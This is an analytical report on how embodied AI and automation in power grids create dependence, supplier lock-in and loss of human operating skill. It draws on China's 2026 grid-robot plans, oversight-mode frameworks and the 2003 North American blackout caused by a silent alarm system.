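# Dependence and lock-in when embodied AI and automation run critical infrastructure

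## Infrastructure, embodied AI and the meaning of dependence

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously disrupt health, safety or economic life, such as power, water, transport and public administration. The operators of these systems have automated parts of their work for decades. Relays cut off faulty power lines, signalling computers keep trains apart, and software helps decide who receives public benefits. More recently, some operators have added machines that move about and respond to their surroundings, such as inspection robots in substations, drones along power lines and driverless taxis on city streets. The worry is that a service may become unable to run without its machines, that they may be too costly to replace, and that too few people may remain who could do the work instead.

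The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. An essential service is one that is crucial for vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The word "necessary" makes dependence part of the definition. An inspection robot would arguably qualify only when people can no longer walk its rounds themselves, so that the service cannot run without it.

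Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and signals. It includes the computer that opens a utility's valve but not the ones that handle its billing. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or driverless car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap between classical robots, many of which do not reason, and AI agents, many of which have no body. Their definition also requires the system to learn through perception and action, which many robots in use cannot do. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

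### One substation, from sensor to control room

A substation is a yard or building where transformers change the voltage of electricity and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. Suppose a tree falls on one of those lines and the current surges. An instrument on the line measures the current and sends the measurement to a protective relay, which in a modern substation is a small computer. The relay compares the current with a limit that an engineer set in advance. If the current is over the limit, the relay signals the breaker to open, which cuts off the line. This takes a fraction of a second and happens without human involvement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) calls this kind of system a control loop, in which a sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (here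 the breaker) changes something physical.

Another device in the substation, the remote terminal unit, then collects readings from the relays and sends them to a control centre that may be far away. The control centre polls its substations at set intervals, five or sixty seconds in NIST's examples, and monitors for urgent alarms between polls. An operator sees on a screen that the breaker has opened and can send a command back, for instance to close it once a crew has cleared the tree. Engineers call this arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and water companies, pipelines and railways use it too.

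Most of this chain runs on fixed rules. An engineer set the relay's limit, for example, and can test it and predict what the relay will do at any given current. Other parts of the chain use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. Some newer local controllers run small models that flag odd readings or balance loads, according to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* by CISA and ASD's ACSC. Models in the control centre search incoming data for early signs of failing equipment.

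Robots enter infrastructure work at the lowest level, as mobile sensors. *Experience from Pilot Implementation of Substation Inspection Robots* (Aridej and Laohanan, 2026) describes a trial at two high-voltage substations in Thailand, one outdoors and one indoors. The robots carried ordinary and thermal cameras and completed more than 150 inspection rounds, covering more than 600 points. They read pressure gauges, checked whether breakers were open or closed, and looked for hot spots. They made thermal scans more often than the usual six-monthly inspections, and one robot detected a temperature imbalance on a 22-kilovolt switch that later led to maintenance. They also misread, or could not read, types of equipment missing from their training data, and experienced staff had to confirm what they flagged. The robots produced only reports and alarms, and other people carried out any repairs or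 switching.

The substation cannot run safely without relays, because no person can react in time. If it lost the models in the control centre, engineers would go back to servicing equipment by the calendar, and if it lost the robot, somebody would walk the round. The service therefore depends most on the relays, the oldest and simplest of the three machines. Dependence has more to do with how soon somebody or something else would have to take over than with how sophisticated a machine is.

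For the same reason, evidence from older automation partly applies to embodied AI. Inspectors who stop walking rounds get out of practice whether a robot or a fixed camera replaces them. Evidence about how the machines fail applies less well. A relay set to the wrong limit makes the same mistake every time, so a test can find it. The Thai robots failed on equipment that their training had not covered, and such cases are hard to list in advance.

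### Why operators automate

Speed is the least controversial reason to automate. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing demands of some processes reliably, which makes automatic controllers necessary. Speed is reason enough to automate a relay, but it is a weak reason to use an inspection robot, since a gauge reading can usually wait a day.

Some of the work is also dangerous. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded between 19.2 and 23.9 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time power-line installers and repairers from 2011 to 2015. The rate for all American workers in 2024 was 3.3, according to the Bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations, 2024*. The difference in years cannot explain a gap of roughly six to one. The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI, 2026) attributes 49% of electrical deaths at work to contact with overhead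 power lines. Machines that repair live lines would take people out of that danger, so the safety case for them is stronger than for machines that read gauges inside substations, which is probably safer work.

The energy sector is also short of workers. The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed more than 700 energy firms, trade unions and educators, and more than half reported critical hiring bottlenecks. Grid companies have 1.4 workers approaching retirement for every young one who enters, compared with 1.2 in the economy as a whole. The IEA expects that two of every three new hires in the energy sector until 2035 will only replace people who retire. This shortage seems to be the best argument for the robots, because if a utility cannot hire an inspector, the alternative to a robot that sometimes misreads a dial is less frequent inspection or none.

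But the IEA also finds that current uses of AI do not significantly reduce demand for electricians, line workers and pipefitters, where the shortage is worst, because their jobs consist mostly of manual tasks to which AI is poorly suited. Better robots could change this, but for now, when a robot finds an overheating switch, a person still has to fix it.

### Dependence, lock-in and loss of operational capacity

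Discussions of automation in public services often confuse dependence, lock-in and operational capacity. A service depends on a system if it cannot maintain an acceptable level of output without it. Lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that users keep a system even when they would not choose it again. These costs include money, time, retraining and interrupted service. Economists connect lock-in with path dependence, the influence of earlier choices on the availability and cost of later ones. Operational capacity is the number of people able to run a service by hand, multiplied by how much each can do. A service can lose capacity because people leave or because those who stay get worse at the work.

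Let *n* be the number of people able to do a job, *r* the amount each can do, and *M* the service's minimum acceptable output. If people are the only substitute for a machine, the service depends on the machine when *n* × *r* < *M*.

A hypothetical utility uses robots to inspect each of its 60 substations once a month. Its five human inspectors can each do 15 inspections a month, or 75 in total, so the utility could switch off the robots and still inspect every substation. If two inspectors retire, the remaining three can do only 45, and the utility depends on the robots. It also depends on them if all five inspectors stay but slow down to 10 inspections each for lack of practice, because they can then do only 50. This loss of ability through disuse is called skill decay, and it is harder to notice than retirements because the staff list doesn't change.

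A utility could also become dependent without losing any people or skill, simply by getting used to a better service. Robots make frequent inspection cheap. If the utility starts to plan its maintenance around weekly rounds, *M* rises from 60 inspections a month to about 260, far more than five fully competent inspectors can do. The Thai trial suggests how this might begin, since more frequent scanning was one of its main benefits.

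Each of the three conditions can occur without the other two. Protective relays, for example, involve only dependence. A grid cannot run without them, but a utility that can buy equivalent relays from several makers is not locked in to any one maker. The utility has also lost no capacity, because nobody could ever do a relay's job by hand.

A utility can be locked in to a robot maker even if its service does not depend on the robots. Suppose the robots have stored ten years of thermal images in a format that only the maker's software can open. The utility still has enough inspectors walking rounds to take over at once, but it renews the contract because leaving would mean losing the archive.

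A utility can lose capacity without having any automated system to depend on or be locked into. One that inspects everything on foot, for example, loses capacity when its experienced staff retire and it cannot replace them.

Perlo and colleagues use "dependent" in another sense. They expect that consumers may come to depend on the owners of embodied AI for goods and services, because the machines give those owners a large productivity advantage. This prediction is about economic power, and it is closer to lock-in than to the question of whether a service can keep running when a machine stops.

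The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A spare machine reduces dependence on the first one, and open data formats make it cheaper to leave a supplier, but neither replaces the skills a utility loses when its crews retire. The utility can rebuild that capacity only through hiring and practice, and both are slow.

They also matter for what counts as a fallback, meaning a way for people to keep a service going when its usual automated system is unavailable. NIST recommends that designers let a system step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation with no automation. A design can still include manual operation long after *n* × *r* has become too small for anyone to carry it out.

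### Four ways to divide control

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) examines how much operators of critical infrastructure should let embodied AI do without asking permission. It distinguishes four modes of oversight and assigns tasks to each.

| Mode | What people do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation; the system runs within preset safety limits | Routine running; balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
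| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take back control if necessary | Steady operation; predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before the system takes them | Restoring service after a failure; reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Managing crises; recovering from disasters |

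Sharma and Pursiainen's crucial distinction is between a human on the loop, where the system acts unless a person stops it, and a human in the loop, where it acts only after a person approves. A single grid may need several modes at once and may have to switch between them, so they do not ask operators to choose one permanently. For robots and drones that inspect energy infrastructure, they recommend a human on or in the loop, with a human in command during large outages. Driverless vehicles would have a human on the loop in routine supervision and use the stricter modes in emergencies. In hospitals, where errors can kill, their default is a human in the loop.

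Sharma and Pursiainen want to keep people involved because past data doesn't cover every way infrastructure can fail. AI systems handle variation that resembles their training data, but some failures resemble nothing in the record, especially cascades, where one failure sets off the next. For example, a power cut disables communications, and without communications it takes longer to restore power. An AI system that has no adequate rules for the conditions it faces may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Sharma and Pursiainen do not expect better technology to remove the problem, because they regard surprise as a permanent feature of systems that depend on one another.

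The jobs assigned to full automation include preventing cascading electrical failures, which seems to conflict with the claim that AI copes badly with such events. This is best explained by the time available to respond. In the first milliseconds no person can act, so a device with tested limits has to. In the hours that follow, people have time to think, and the situation is less likely to match anything the designers foresaw. If this is right, full automation is acceptable in the first moments because there is no human alternative and engineers can verify a narrow function in advance. It would not follow that a learning system should have the same freedom as a relay.

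One objection is that people also learn from the past, and few control-room operators have lived through a major cascade. Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept this. They acknowledge that stress, overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis, and that a stream of AI-generated alerts can worsen the overload. But they argue that people understand context better than machines do and can improvise. That is plausible, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment comparing how people and machines handle the same unfamiliar failure.

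If they are right about what people can contribute, every mode except full automation needs people who are still able to contribute it. A supervisor on the loop must notice when the system has gone wrong and be able to take over and run the equipment. An approver in the loop who no longer understands switching can only approve the AI's proposal or reject it without offering an alternative. Even a human in command, who sets limits on what the AI may do, needs crews to do the work that the AI is not allowed to do.

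Practitioners expect to reduce human involvement over time, which makes this harder. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one interviewee supported keeping a human in the loop for the energy industry at first, but expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The study concerns generative AI rather than robots, but the effect on how much practice operators get should be similar. An operator who approves every switching step practises the decision each time, while one who only watches practises it only when something goes wrong, which is rare in a reliable system. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulation training, exercises and operator experience, but do not say how many trained people a utility would need or how it would find out that it had too few.

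## Robots in China's power grid

China's two big grid companies want to put thousands of robots into substations. State Grid runs the network in 26 of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions, and China Southern Power Grid runs it in the other five. State Grid planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, roughly $1 billion. If the robots work as intended, they will take over much of the routine work that keeps technicians in practice.

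### The 2026 purchase plan

The figures come from an internal State Grid document that the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported in April 2026. Jiemian's own English version, by Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, credits them to people familiar with the matter. According to Yang, in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run*, a report for the South China Morning Post, Jiemian saw the plan itself. VnEconomy, a Vietnamese business outlet, added that neither State Grid nor the robot makers had answered the Post's request for comment. (Li's article converts the sum to $9.4 billion, which is a slip. Caixin's *Business Brief April 27* (2026) gives $994.7 million.)

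The plan divides 5.8 billion yuan among three kinds of machine. Each average price below is the budget for that kind divided by the number of machines.

| Machine | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average price (yuan) | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Patrolling substations, power lines and mountainous terrain |
| Two-armed robot | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling substation equipment and responding to faults |
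| Humanoid robot | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Live-line work |

Live-line work means repairing or altering a line while it carries current, so that customers keep their power. The humanoids meant for it make up 6% of the machines but account for 43% of hardware spending, so State Grid would spend the most on the hardest of the three jobs. The remaining 1 billion yuan goes to research (800 million) and staff training (200 million), according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家電網據報已內部印發具身智能發展規劃，年內總投資約68億*, a Hong Kong summary of Jiemian's Chinese report.

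Li reports that State Grid expects robot "penetration" in key regions to reach 30% in 2026 and more than 80% in 2027, with mostly autonomous operations by 2030. Li doesn't define the term. China has roughly 100,000 substations, so 5,000 four-legged robots would cover about 5% of them at one per substation. Either the key regions are small or the percentages measure something other than the share of substations with a robot.

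It is also unclear how many machines have arrived. The plan called for pilot orders in the first quarter of 2026, the bulk in the third and the rest in the fourth. But on 6 November, *机器人投入电力现场* (林, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai, still described the purchase as planned and gave no delivery figures. The plan would be a large jump from suppliers' recent sales. Yijiahe, a longtime supplier to the power sector, sold that sector about 256 million yuan's worth of robots in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to *关于上海证券交易所对公司2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (亿嘉和, 2026), a filing with the Shanghai stock exchange. State Grid's hardware budget for 2026 is about 23 times Yijiahe's 2025 sales to the sector.

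Government policy also gives the utilities a reason to buy robots, largely apart from cost. In June 2026 two government bodies directed state-owned companies to test embodied AI in their operations, as part of a drive to put more than 10,000 humanoids into commercial use by the end of the year, according to Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026). Each company under central government control must offer at least ten settings where humanoids can train. The order could create path dependence early, because a utility that has rebuilt its inspection routine around robots will find it awkward to go back, whether or not the robots were good value.

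### From reading gauges to operating switches

Most of the robots' useful work so far is patrolling, much as in the Thai trial. The robot photographs the equipment at each stop, and software reads the dials in the pictures. A thermal camera shows loose or corroded connections, which have higher resistance than sound ones and heat up. Wang Yongli, an energy researcher at North China Electric Power University, told Yicai that robots in Southern Grid's pilots already patrol switch cabinets (the steel boxes that house breakers and their controls) and take infrared readings by themselves.

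In October 2026 the China Electric Power Research Institute finished a robot that tests the porcelain insulators on high-voltage lines, sparing workers the danger of climbing the tower. According to Global Times, it checks a string of 35 insulators in six minutes with more than 95% accuracy. The accuracy is harder to judge than the safety benefit, because if 95% is the chance of a correct verdict on each insulator, the robot would still get one or two wrong per string on average.

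Operating grid equipment is much harder for robots than inspecting it. In the autumn of 2026, Southern Grid held a contest at a training base in Dongguan to test how well robots could do it. Of the 93 teams that entered, 15 got through an online simulation and brought their robots to the site. The robots had to patrol a substation, cut the power in an emergency, and test for voltage before someone replaced a customer's meter. The rules required an AI model to produce the robot's movements directly, and the robot had to complete the whole sequence of tasks without help (朱, 2026, *2026年电力具身智能应用大赛复赛在东莞开赛*).

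Liang Shouyu, who heads Southern Grid's AI research centre, told Yicai that in such a chain the robot receives an order, plans a route, reaches the right cabinet, opens the door, follows the operating procedure, completes the switching, presses the buttons, closes the cabinet and returns. Many robots on the market can perform parts of this in a demonstration because an engineer has programmed the movements beforehand. In the contest, many teams failed at the cabinet door. Liang blamed weak decision-making over long tasks rather than poor dexterity.

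The more steps a job has, the more likely the robot is to fail at one of them. If a job has eight steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole job only 66% of the time (0.95^8). At 99% per step it finishes 92% of the time, which is still poor for a machine that works among high-voltage equipment. This is presumably why Liang wants the reliability of key actions to approach 100% before the utilities deploy robots widely.

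Voltage testing is a shorter job, in which electricians check that a circuit is dead before they touch it. The robot has to pick the tester from several tools and place its tip on a small contact point. If it misses the contact and reports no voltage, the next person to touch the circuit may be electrocuted. In *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*, 林 (2026) reports that several teams said the real site demanded far more of their robots than the laboratory, where the floor and the position of the equipment are ideal.

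Robotic live-line work is also at an early stage. In November 2026, a robot worked on a 10-kilovolt line in the city of Luoyang with millimetre-level accuracy, according to Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026). The one-sentence item does not specify whether a person was steering the robot. In Wenzhou, State Grid's local company developed another robot with Westlake University. According to 包 (2026), *带电作业具身智能机器人亮相2026年世界青年科学家峰会*, line workers first operated it by remote control while it recorded several hundred examples totalling more than 20 hours. The developers used the recordings to train a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot learned to pick up clamps, grasp a conductor and join one conductor to another.

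The robot can work by itself, and a person can take over at any time. Under Sharma and Pursiainen's definitions, this puts the human on the loop, though the developers call their safeguard a human in the loop. The difference is important on a live line, where a supervisor may have very little time to notice a wrong movement and stop it.

The training method gives utilities another reason to keep skilled crews, besides emergencies. The Wenzhou robot has learned a few movements, and its backers hope such machines will eventually do more than 60 kinds of maintenance on local distribution lines. Southern Grid's humanoids in Guangdong likewise learn by imitating young engineers, according to LaPresse's *Cina, robot umanoidi impiegati in un'azienda per la manutenzione della rete elettrica* (2026). If every new task needs a person to demonstrate it, a utility that lets its crews dwindle will lose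 the people who can train the robots as well as those who can take over when the robots fail.

### Huangpu's results and the view from November

The strongest claim for robots already at work concerns Huangpu, a district of Guangzhou. Humanoid and four-legged robots there recognise faults with over 90% accuracy and replace over 80% of repetitive manual inspection, according to Southern Grid materials reported in September by 林 (2026) in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*.

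These are the company's own figures, and the first could mean several things. If the robots find 90% of faults, they miss one in ten. If 90% of all their verdicts are correct, false alarms become a problem too. In 1,000 checks on equipment with 10 real faults, a robot that is right 90% of the time about both faulty and sound equipment would find nine faults, miss one and raise 99 false alarms. Somebody would then have to look into 108 alarms. On either reading, 90% is well short of Liang's own standard for patrols, which is zero errors from the first photograph to the finished report.

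The second figure covers only repetitive inspection, not the rest of a technician's job, such as repairs, complicated switching and unexpected faults. It also doesn't cover what happened to the people who used to do the inspecting.

Other people in the industry are more cautious. In 林's November report, insiders said the industry was still running small trials, with larger trials and standard-setting to come, and expected large-scale use to take several more years. In Yicai Global's *China’s Energy Industry Is Becoming Testing Ground for Embodied AI* (2026), investor Guo Tao says some valuable applications have passed a pilot at a single site but are "still far from mass implementation". Robotics founder Pang Haitian claims in the same article that machines can completely replace manual inspection at remote power facilities, though he has an interest in this being true.

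Huangpu's results and the November reports are compatible if the robots are good at patrols in a few well-prepared places and poor at nearly everything else. Patrol robots have been in use for some time. State Grid signed a 1 billion yuan agreement with the maker Deep Robotics in 2023 that covered more than 1,000 substations, and Li counts over 600 deployment projects by 2025. The small trials mostly concern newer robots meant to open cabinets and operate the equipment inside. Because machines can take over patrols first, robots could affect technicians' practice well before they can do the whole job. But if insiders are right about the timetable, 80% penetration in 2027 looks unachievable for anything beyond patrols.

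### Who would help a thousand robots

Liang also said in the November report that once hundreds or thousands of robots are running, the utility cannot fall back on people to rescue them from a distance. He was referring especially to remote, unstaffed substations, where a robot must charge itself, avoid obstacles and get up again after a fall.

Liang is probably right about emergencies, but he overstates the problem for ordinary days. If each of State Grid's 8,500 robots needed ten minutes of remote help a day, the total would be about 1,400 hours, or the daily work of some 180 people, which a company of State Grid's size could surely afford. With those 180 people spread over three shifts, 60 would be on duty at any time. If a storm left 2,000 robots stuck at once, those 60 would need more than five hours to give each robot its ten minutes, just when the utility most wanted to know the state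 of its substations. And nobody can free a jammed cabinet door over a video link if the robot's arm has failed.

Liang's answer is to make the robots more independent. He thinks the industry needs, at a minimum, robots that can handle problems almost as well as a person could. This is in tension with Sharma and Pursiainen's advice to keep a human on or in the loop for inspection robots, which assumes that there are enough people to watch them. Liang doubts that there will be. More capable robots would need rescuing less often, but the staff who handled the few remaining failures would have little recent practice.

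If technicians seldom visited a remote substation, a robot there takes little practice away from them. The danger is that the minimum acceptable output, *M*, rises at a site where nobody is near enough to take over when the robot stops. The oil company Sinopec already has a robot that goes round a tank area at its Zhenhai refinery 12 times a day, which a crew on foot would struggle to match.

### Guangming, the model behind the machines

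State Grid also has its own AI model, Guangming, and prefers to buy robots that work closely with it. There is little public information about what Guangming does. *Es oficial*, an article on the Spanish news site OKDiario, reports that State Grid presented the model in December 2024 as a "super brain" for the grid. According to the provincial government, a tool based on Guangming warned of a possible overload in the city of Changsha and within minutes proposed a change in how the area got its power.

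Southern Grid's Dawate model also seems to be advisory. 南方電網 (2026) describes a planning tool built on the model that diagnoses weak points in a local network, drafts improvements, tests them in simulation, estimates the cost and writes a report, all in about ten minutes. People then have time to reject the plan before it is carried out.

Robots could change this. Wang expects a mature system in which a large model understands and decides, digital systems coordinate, and robots carry out the work on site. The model would then be instructing robots that work in switch cabinets instead of making suggestions to a dispatcher. Nothing in the Changsha example suggests that Guangming works this way today, but State Grid's goal of mostly autonomous operations by 2030 points that way. Whether a person would still approve each switching step matters far more than the model's ability to propose it.

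Guangming also affects lock-in. State Grid's plan requires every robot to meet the company's technical standard, and favours suppliers that can integrate with Guangming and run their software locally to protect data. Li's list of suppliers includes Unitree, Agibot, UBTECH and Fourier Intelligence. If all their robots follow one standard and work with one model, State Grid can replace one maker with another fairly cheaply. Replacing Guangming would be harder, because thousands of machines and the routines around them would have been built to fit it. State Grid owns the model, so no outside supplier could exploit this to raise prices. The company could still keep a mediocre model because changing it would be too disruptive.

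### Less practice or fewer people

At Huangpu's 80%, a utility whose 100 technicians each do ten inspection rounds a week would hand 800 of the 1,000 rounds to robots and leave 200 for people. It could keep all its technicians and give each of them fewer rounds, or keep fewer technicians so that each still gets the full practice of ten rounds a week.

| Technicians who stay | Rounds each does in a normal week | Rounds they could do without robots, at the old speed | Time needed for one week's rounds |
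|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 a week | 1 week |
| 50 | 4 | 500 a week | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 10 | 200 a week | 5 weeks |

If the robots stop, the 20 technicians who kept doing ten rounds a week would need five weeks to do what the utility used to do in one. The 100 technicians doing two rounds a week each could do it in one week, but only if they were still as quick as before. If lack of practice had halved their speed, they would manage 500 rounds a week, still two and a half times what the 20 can do. The larger group stays ahead as long as each member can do more than two rounds a week, a fifth of the old rate. Lack of practice seems unlikely to slow anyone that much at walking round a substation.

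Keeping everyone therefore allows far more inspection rounds. But practice may mainly protect the ability to notice subtle problems, rather than speed. An experienced inspector notices that a transformer sounds wrong or that a reading is odd for the weather. Someone who does two rounds a week may complete all ten when needed and still miss what a more practised inspector would have caught. How quickly such skills fade can be measured, as researchers have done in other occupations, such as flying. The better choice probably also depends on the emergency. After a storm, a utility needs many people to check many sites for obvious damage, but for one obscure fault in a critical substation it needs a few people who know the equipment very well.

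The choice is hard because the robots leave only 200 rounds of practice a week, however many people share them. The utility can give people more practice only by adding rounds that the service doesn't strictly need. It could, for instance, have technicians repeat 300 of the robots' rounds each week. All 100 technicians would then do five rounds each, and their findings would also show how often the robots were wrong. But the robots would save 500 rounds of human work a week instead of 800, and an accountant would count the difference as waste.

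Robots will take the easy rounds first, since these have the clearest procedures. The 200 that remain may be more demanding and keep experienced people sharper than 200 average rounds would. But recruits usually learn on easy rounds, and few of those would be left.

### Which course the utilities seem to be taking

The companies' public statements suggest that people will stay and do other work. Hu Rong, a senior figure in Southern Grid's digital subsidiary, said at the contest that the robots were meant to free staff from dangerous and repetitive labour. Liang has spoken of letting people concentrate on more creative work. LaPresse reports that Southern Grid calls its machines "digital employees" and that they work alongside human engineers. This is closest to the first row of the table, in which everyone is kept on but each person gets little practice. However, the company does not commit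 to a number of staff in any of these statements, and the contest's organisers also described the contest as a step towards "machines replacing people" in high-risk work.

The financial case for the robots favours employing fewer people. Executives told Jiemian that an inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, and that a robot, now priced at around 1 million yuan, would become economical at 600,000 to 700,000. At that price, it would pay for itself in a little over two years if it saved the cost of one inspector. Official estimates in the same article put the saving higher, at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year per robot, or the cost of about two to three inspectors. Some of that might come from preventing faults, but a utility saves on labour only if it stops paying inspectors or moves them into jobs it would otherwise have hired someone to do.

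The second possibility is realistic in an industry where, as the IEA found, more people are nearing retirement than entering. A utility might dismiss nobody, reassign its inspectors to repair work and not replace those who leave. Every statement about freeing staff would be true, but after ten years the utility would have gradually moved from the first row of the table towards the third.

A contract from June 2026 hints at a different outcome. Shenhao, which makes robots for power grids, agreed to supply robots and maintenance for 1.167 billion yuan. According to 钛媒体's *申昊科技：不存在违反信息公平披露的情形* (2026), 327 million of this pays for the robots and their upkeep, while 840 million, or 72%, pays for human maintenance staff. The customer is a technology company rather than a grid operator, so this is indirect evidence at best. Shenhao will record only its net earnings on the labour, which usually means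 that somebody else supplies the workers. In an arrangement like this, the people who can take over from the robots exist, but they work for a contractor, and the customer could lose them when the contract ends.

Press accounts of State Grid's plan don't specify whether the 200 million yuan for training, about 3% of the plan, will go towards maintaining manual skills or teaching staff to run robots. They also don't give the number of technicians before and after the robots arrived, or the number of rounds that people still walk. A utility must already have both figures in its staff records and work orders. If State Grid or Southern Grid published them each year, outsiders could see which row of the table it was heading for while it still had enough experienced people to change course.

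## Power control rooms: the blackouts of 2003 and 2015

Field robots still do too little grid work for their failure to black out a city, but operators have relied on control-room software for decades, and it has failed them at bad moments. In Ohio in 2003, the alarms stopped without the operators knowing, though they could still control their grid. In Ukraine in 2015, operators knew at once that they had lost control, and crews drove to substations to restore power by hand.

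### What operators see

Operators in a grid control room keep generation equal to demand and the current on every line within its limits. They also prepare for the next failure by following the N-1 rule, which requires that a grid be able to lose any one line or power station without overloading the rest. When a line fails, its current shifts to the remaining lines, and operators have to rearrange the grid until it could survive another loss. In 2003, North American rules gave them 30 minutes to do this.

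Operators see almost none of the grid directly. Readings from substations reach them through SCADA, and a set of programs called an energy management system turns the readings into a form they can use. One program, the state estimator, fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network to work out the voltage and flow at each point. Another, contingency analysis, removes one line or power station at a time from the model and calculates what would then overload.

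Operators can't watch every reading at once, so from minute to minute they rely most on alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) compares these to the warning lights in a car. A status alarm goes off when a breaker opens or closes unexpectedly, and a limit alarm goes off when a voltage or current passes a set threshold. Without alarms, operators would have to page through one display after another looking for trouble. Their other sources of information are the telephone, a few instruments wired directly to the room and, in many control rooms, a large wall map of the grid.

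### FirstEnergy's silent alarms

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had no such map. Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, its alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind that alarm and overflowed the program's memory. From then on, no alarms appeared on the screens or in the log. Alarm systems can include a warning that they have stopped working, but FirstEnergy's did not, so nothing alerted the operators to the failure.

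The table lists the afternoon's events from that point on. A line "trips" when its relays disconnect it. The lines in the table ran at 345 kilovolts and were the main routes for power into the Cleveland area.

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm and see no problem |
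| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Screens slow down; technicians get automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | Power stations and other control centres begin to phone about disturbances |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | AEP tells them at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that nothing seems to be updating | At least one operator knows that the software has failed |
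| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | They know they are in trouble but have not declared an emergency |

Within about six minutes of the last trip, the grid of the north-eastern United States and Ontario was breaking up into separate islands. The blackout covered an area with an estimated 50 million people, in eight states and one Canadian province. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

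When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the system moved the alarm program to the backup server in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed it. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. The control room's paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines because they had received no new values, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

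The operators' mistake was easy to make, because on a normal day the absence of alarms is good evidence that the grid is working properly. When AEP phoned a second time, at 15:19, to confirm that the line had tripped, the FirstEnergy operator answered that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. A worker at the Perry nuclear plant called about a voltage spike and said, "I know something ain't right". The operators trusted the outdated information on their screens over these calls and decided that the trouble was probably on somebody else's system.

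Most of FirstEnergy's energy management system was still working. It collected accurate readings, passed them to neighbouring control centres and could still operate equipment. The operators could have searched the displays by hand if they had known they needed to. FirstEnergy therefore had the staff and controls for a manual fallback, but couldn't use it until somebody realised that part of the system had failed.

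This adds a condition to the comparison of *n* × *r* with *M*. Let *D* be the time people take to notice a failure, *A* the time they take to act, and *T* the time before the damage is beyond their control. A fallback works only if *D* + *A* < *T*. At FirstEnergy, *T* was about 60 minutes, from the loss of Harding–Chamberlin to the loss of Sammis–Star. For the first 36 minutes, the operators did not know that their software had failed, which left about 24 minutes to act.

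The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 12% of what FirstEnergy was supplying at 15:00. But the company had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and few breakers it could open remotely to do so. Its plan relied on calling out staff to disconnect groups of customers in turn. Even if the operators had decided to do this at 15:42, the 24 minutes left before Sammis–Star tripped might not have been enough.

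Repair had also become risky by then. Only a complete restart would have brought the alarms back, but FirstEnergy did not learn this from the manufacturer until after the blackout. Technicians and operators discussed a restart after 15:42 and rejected it, because it might take a long time and would leave them with even fewer of the functions they needed while the grid was in danger.

### How much the software was to blame

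In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. It objected to any account in which the cause is that "the alarm processor failed", which challenges a reading of the blackout as a case of dependence on automation. A lot of evidence supports NERC's view. All three lines that tripped between 15:05 and 15:41 did so because they touched overgrown trees, while loaded to 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy's last major software update was in 1998, and its alarm program had failed before, though not in this way.

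The operators also had little preparation for an emergency. According to the Task Force, they had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. The 2003 blackout is therefore poor evidence that relying on software erodes emergency skills, because these operators had never had the chance to learn them.

Dependence is still relevant despite NERC's objection. Managers let operators rely on one program to know what was happening on the grid, and had no way to tell when that program had stopped. That human decision made the electricity service depend on the program.

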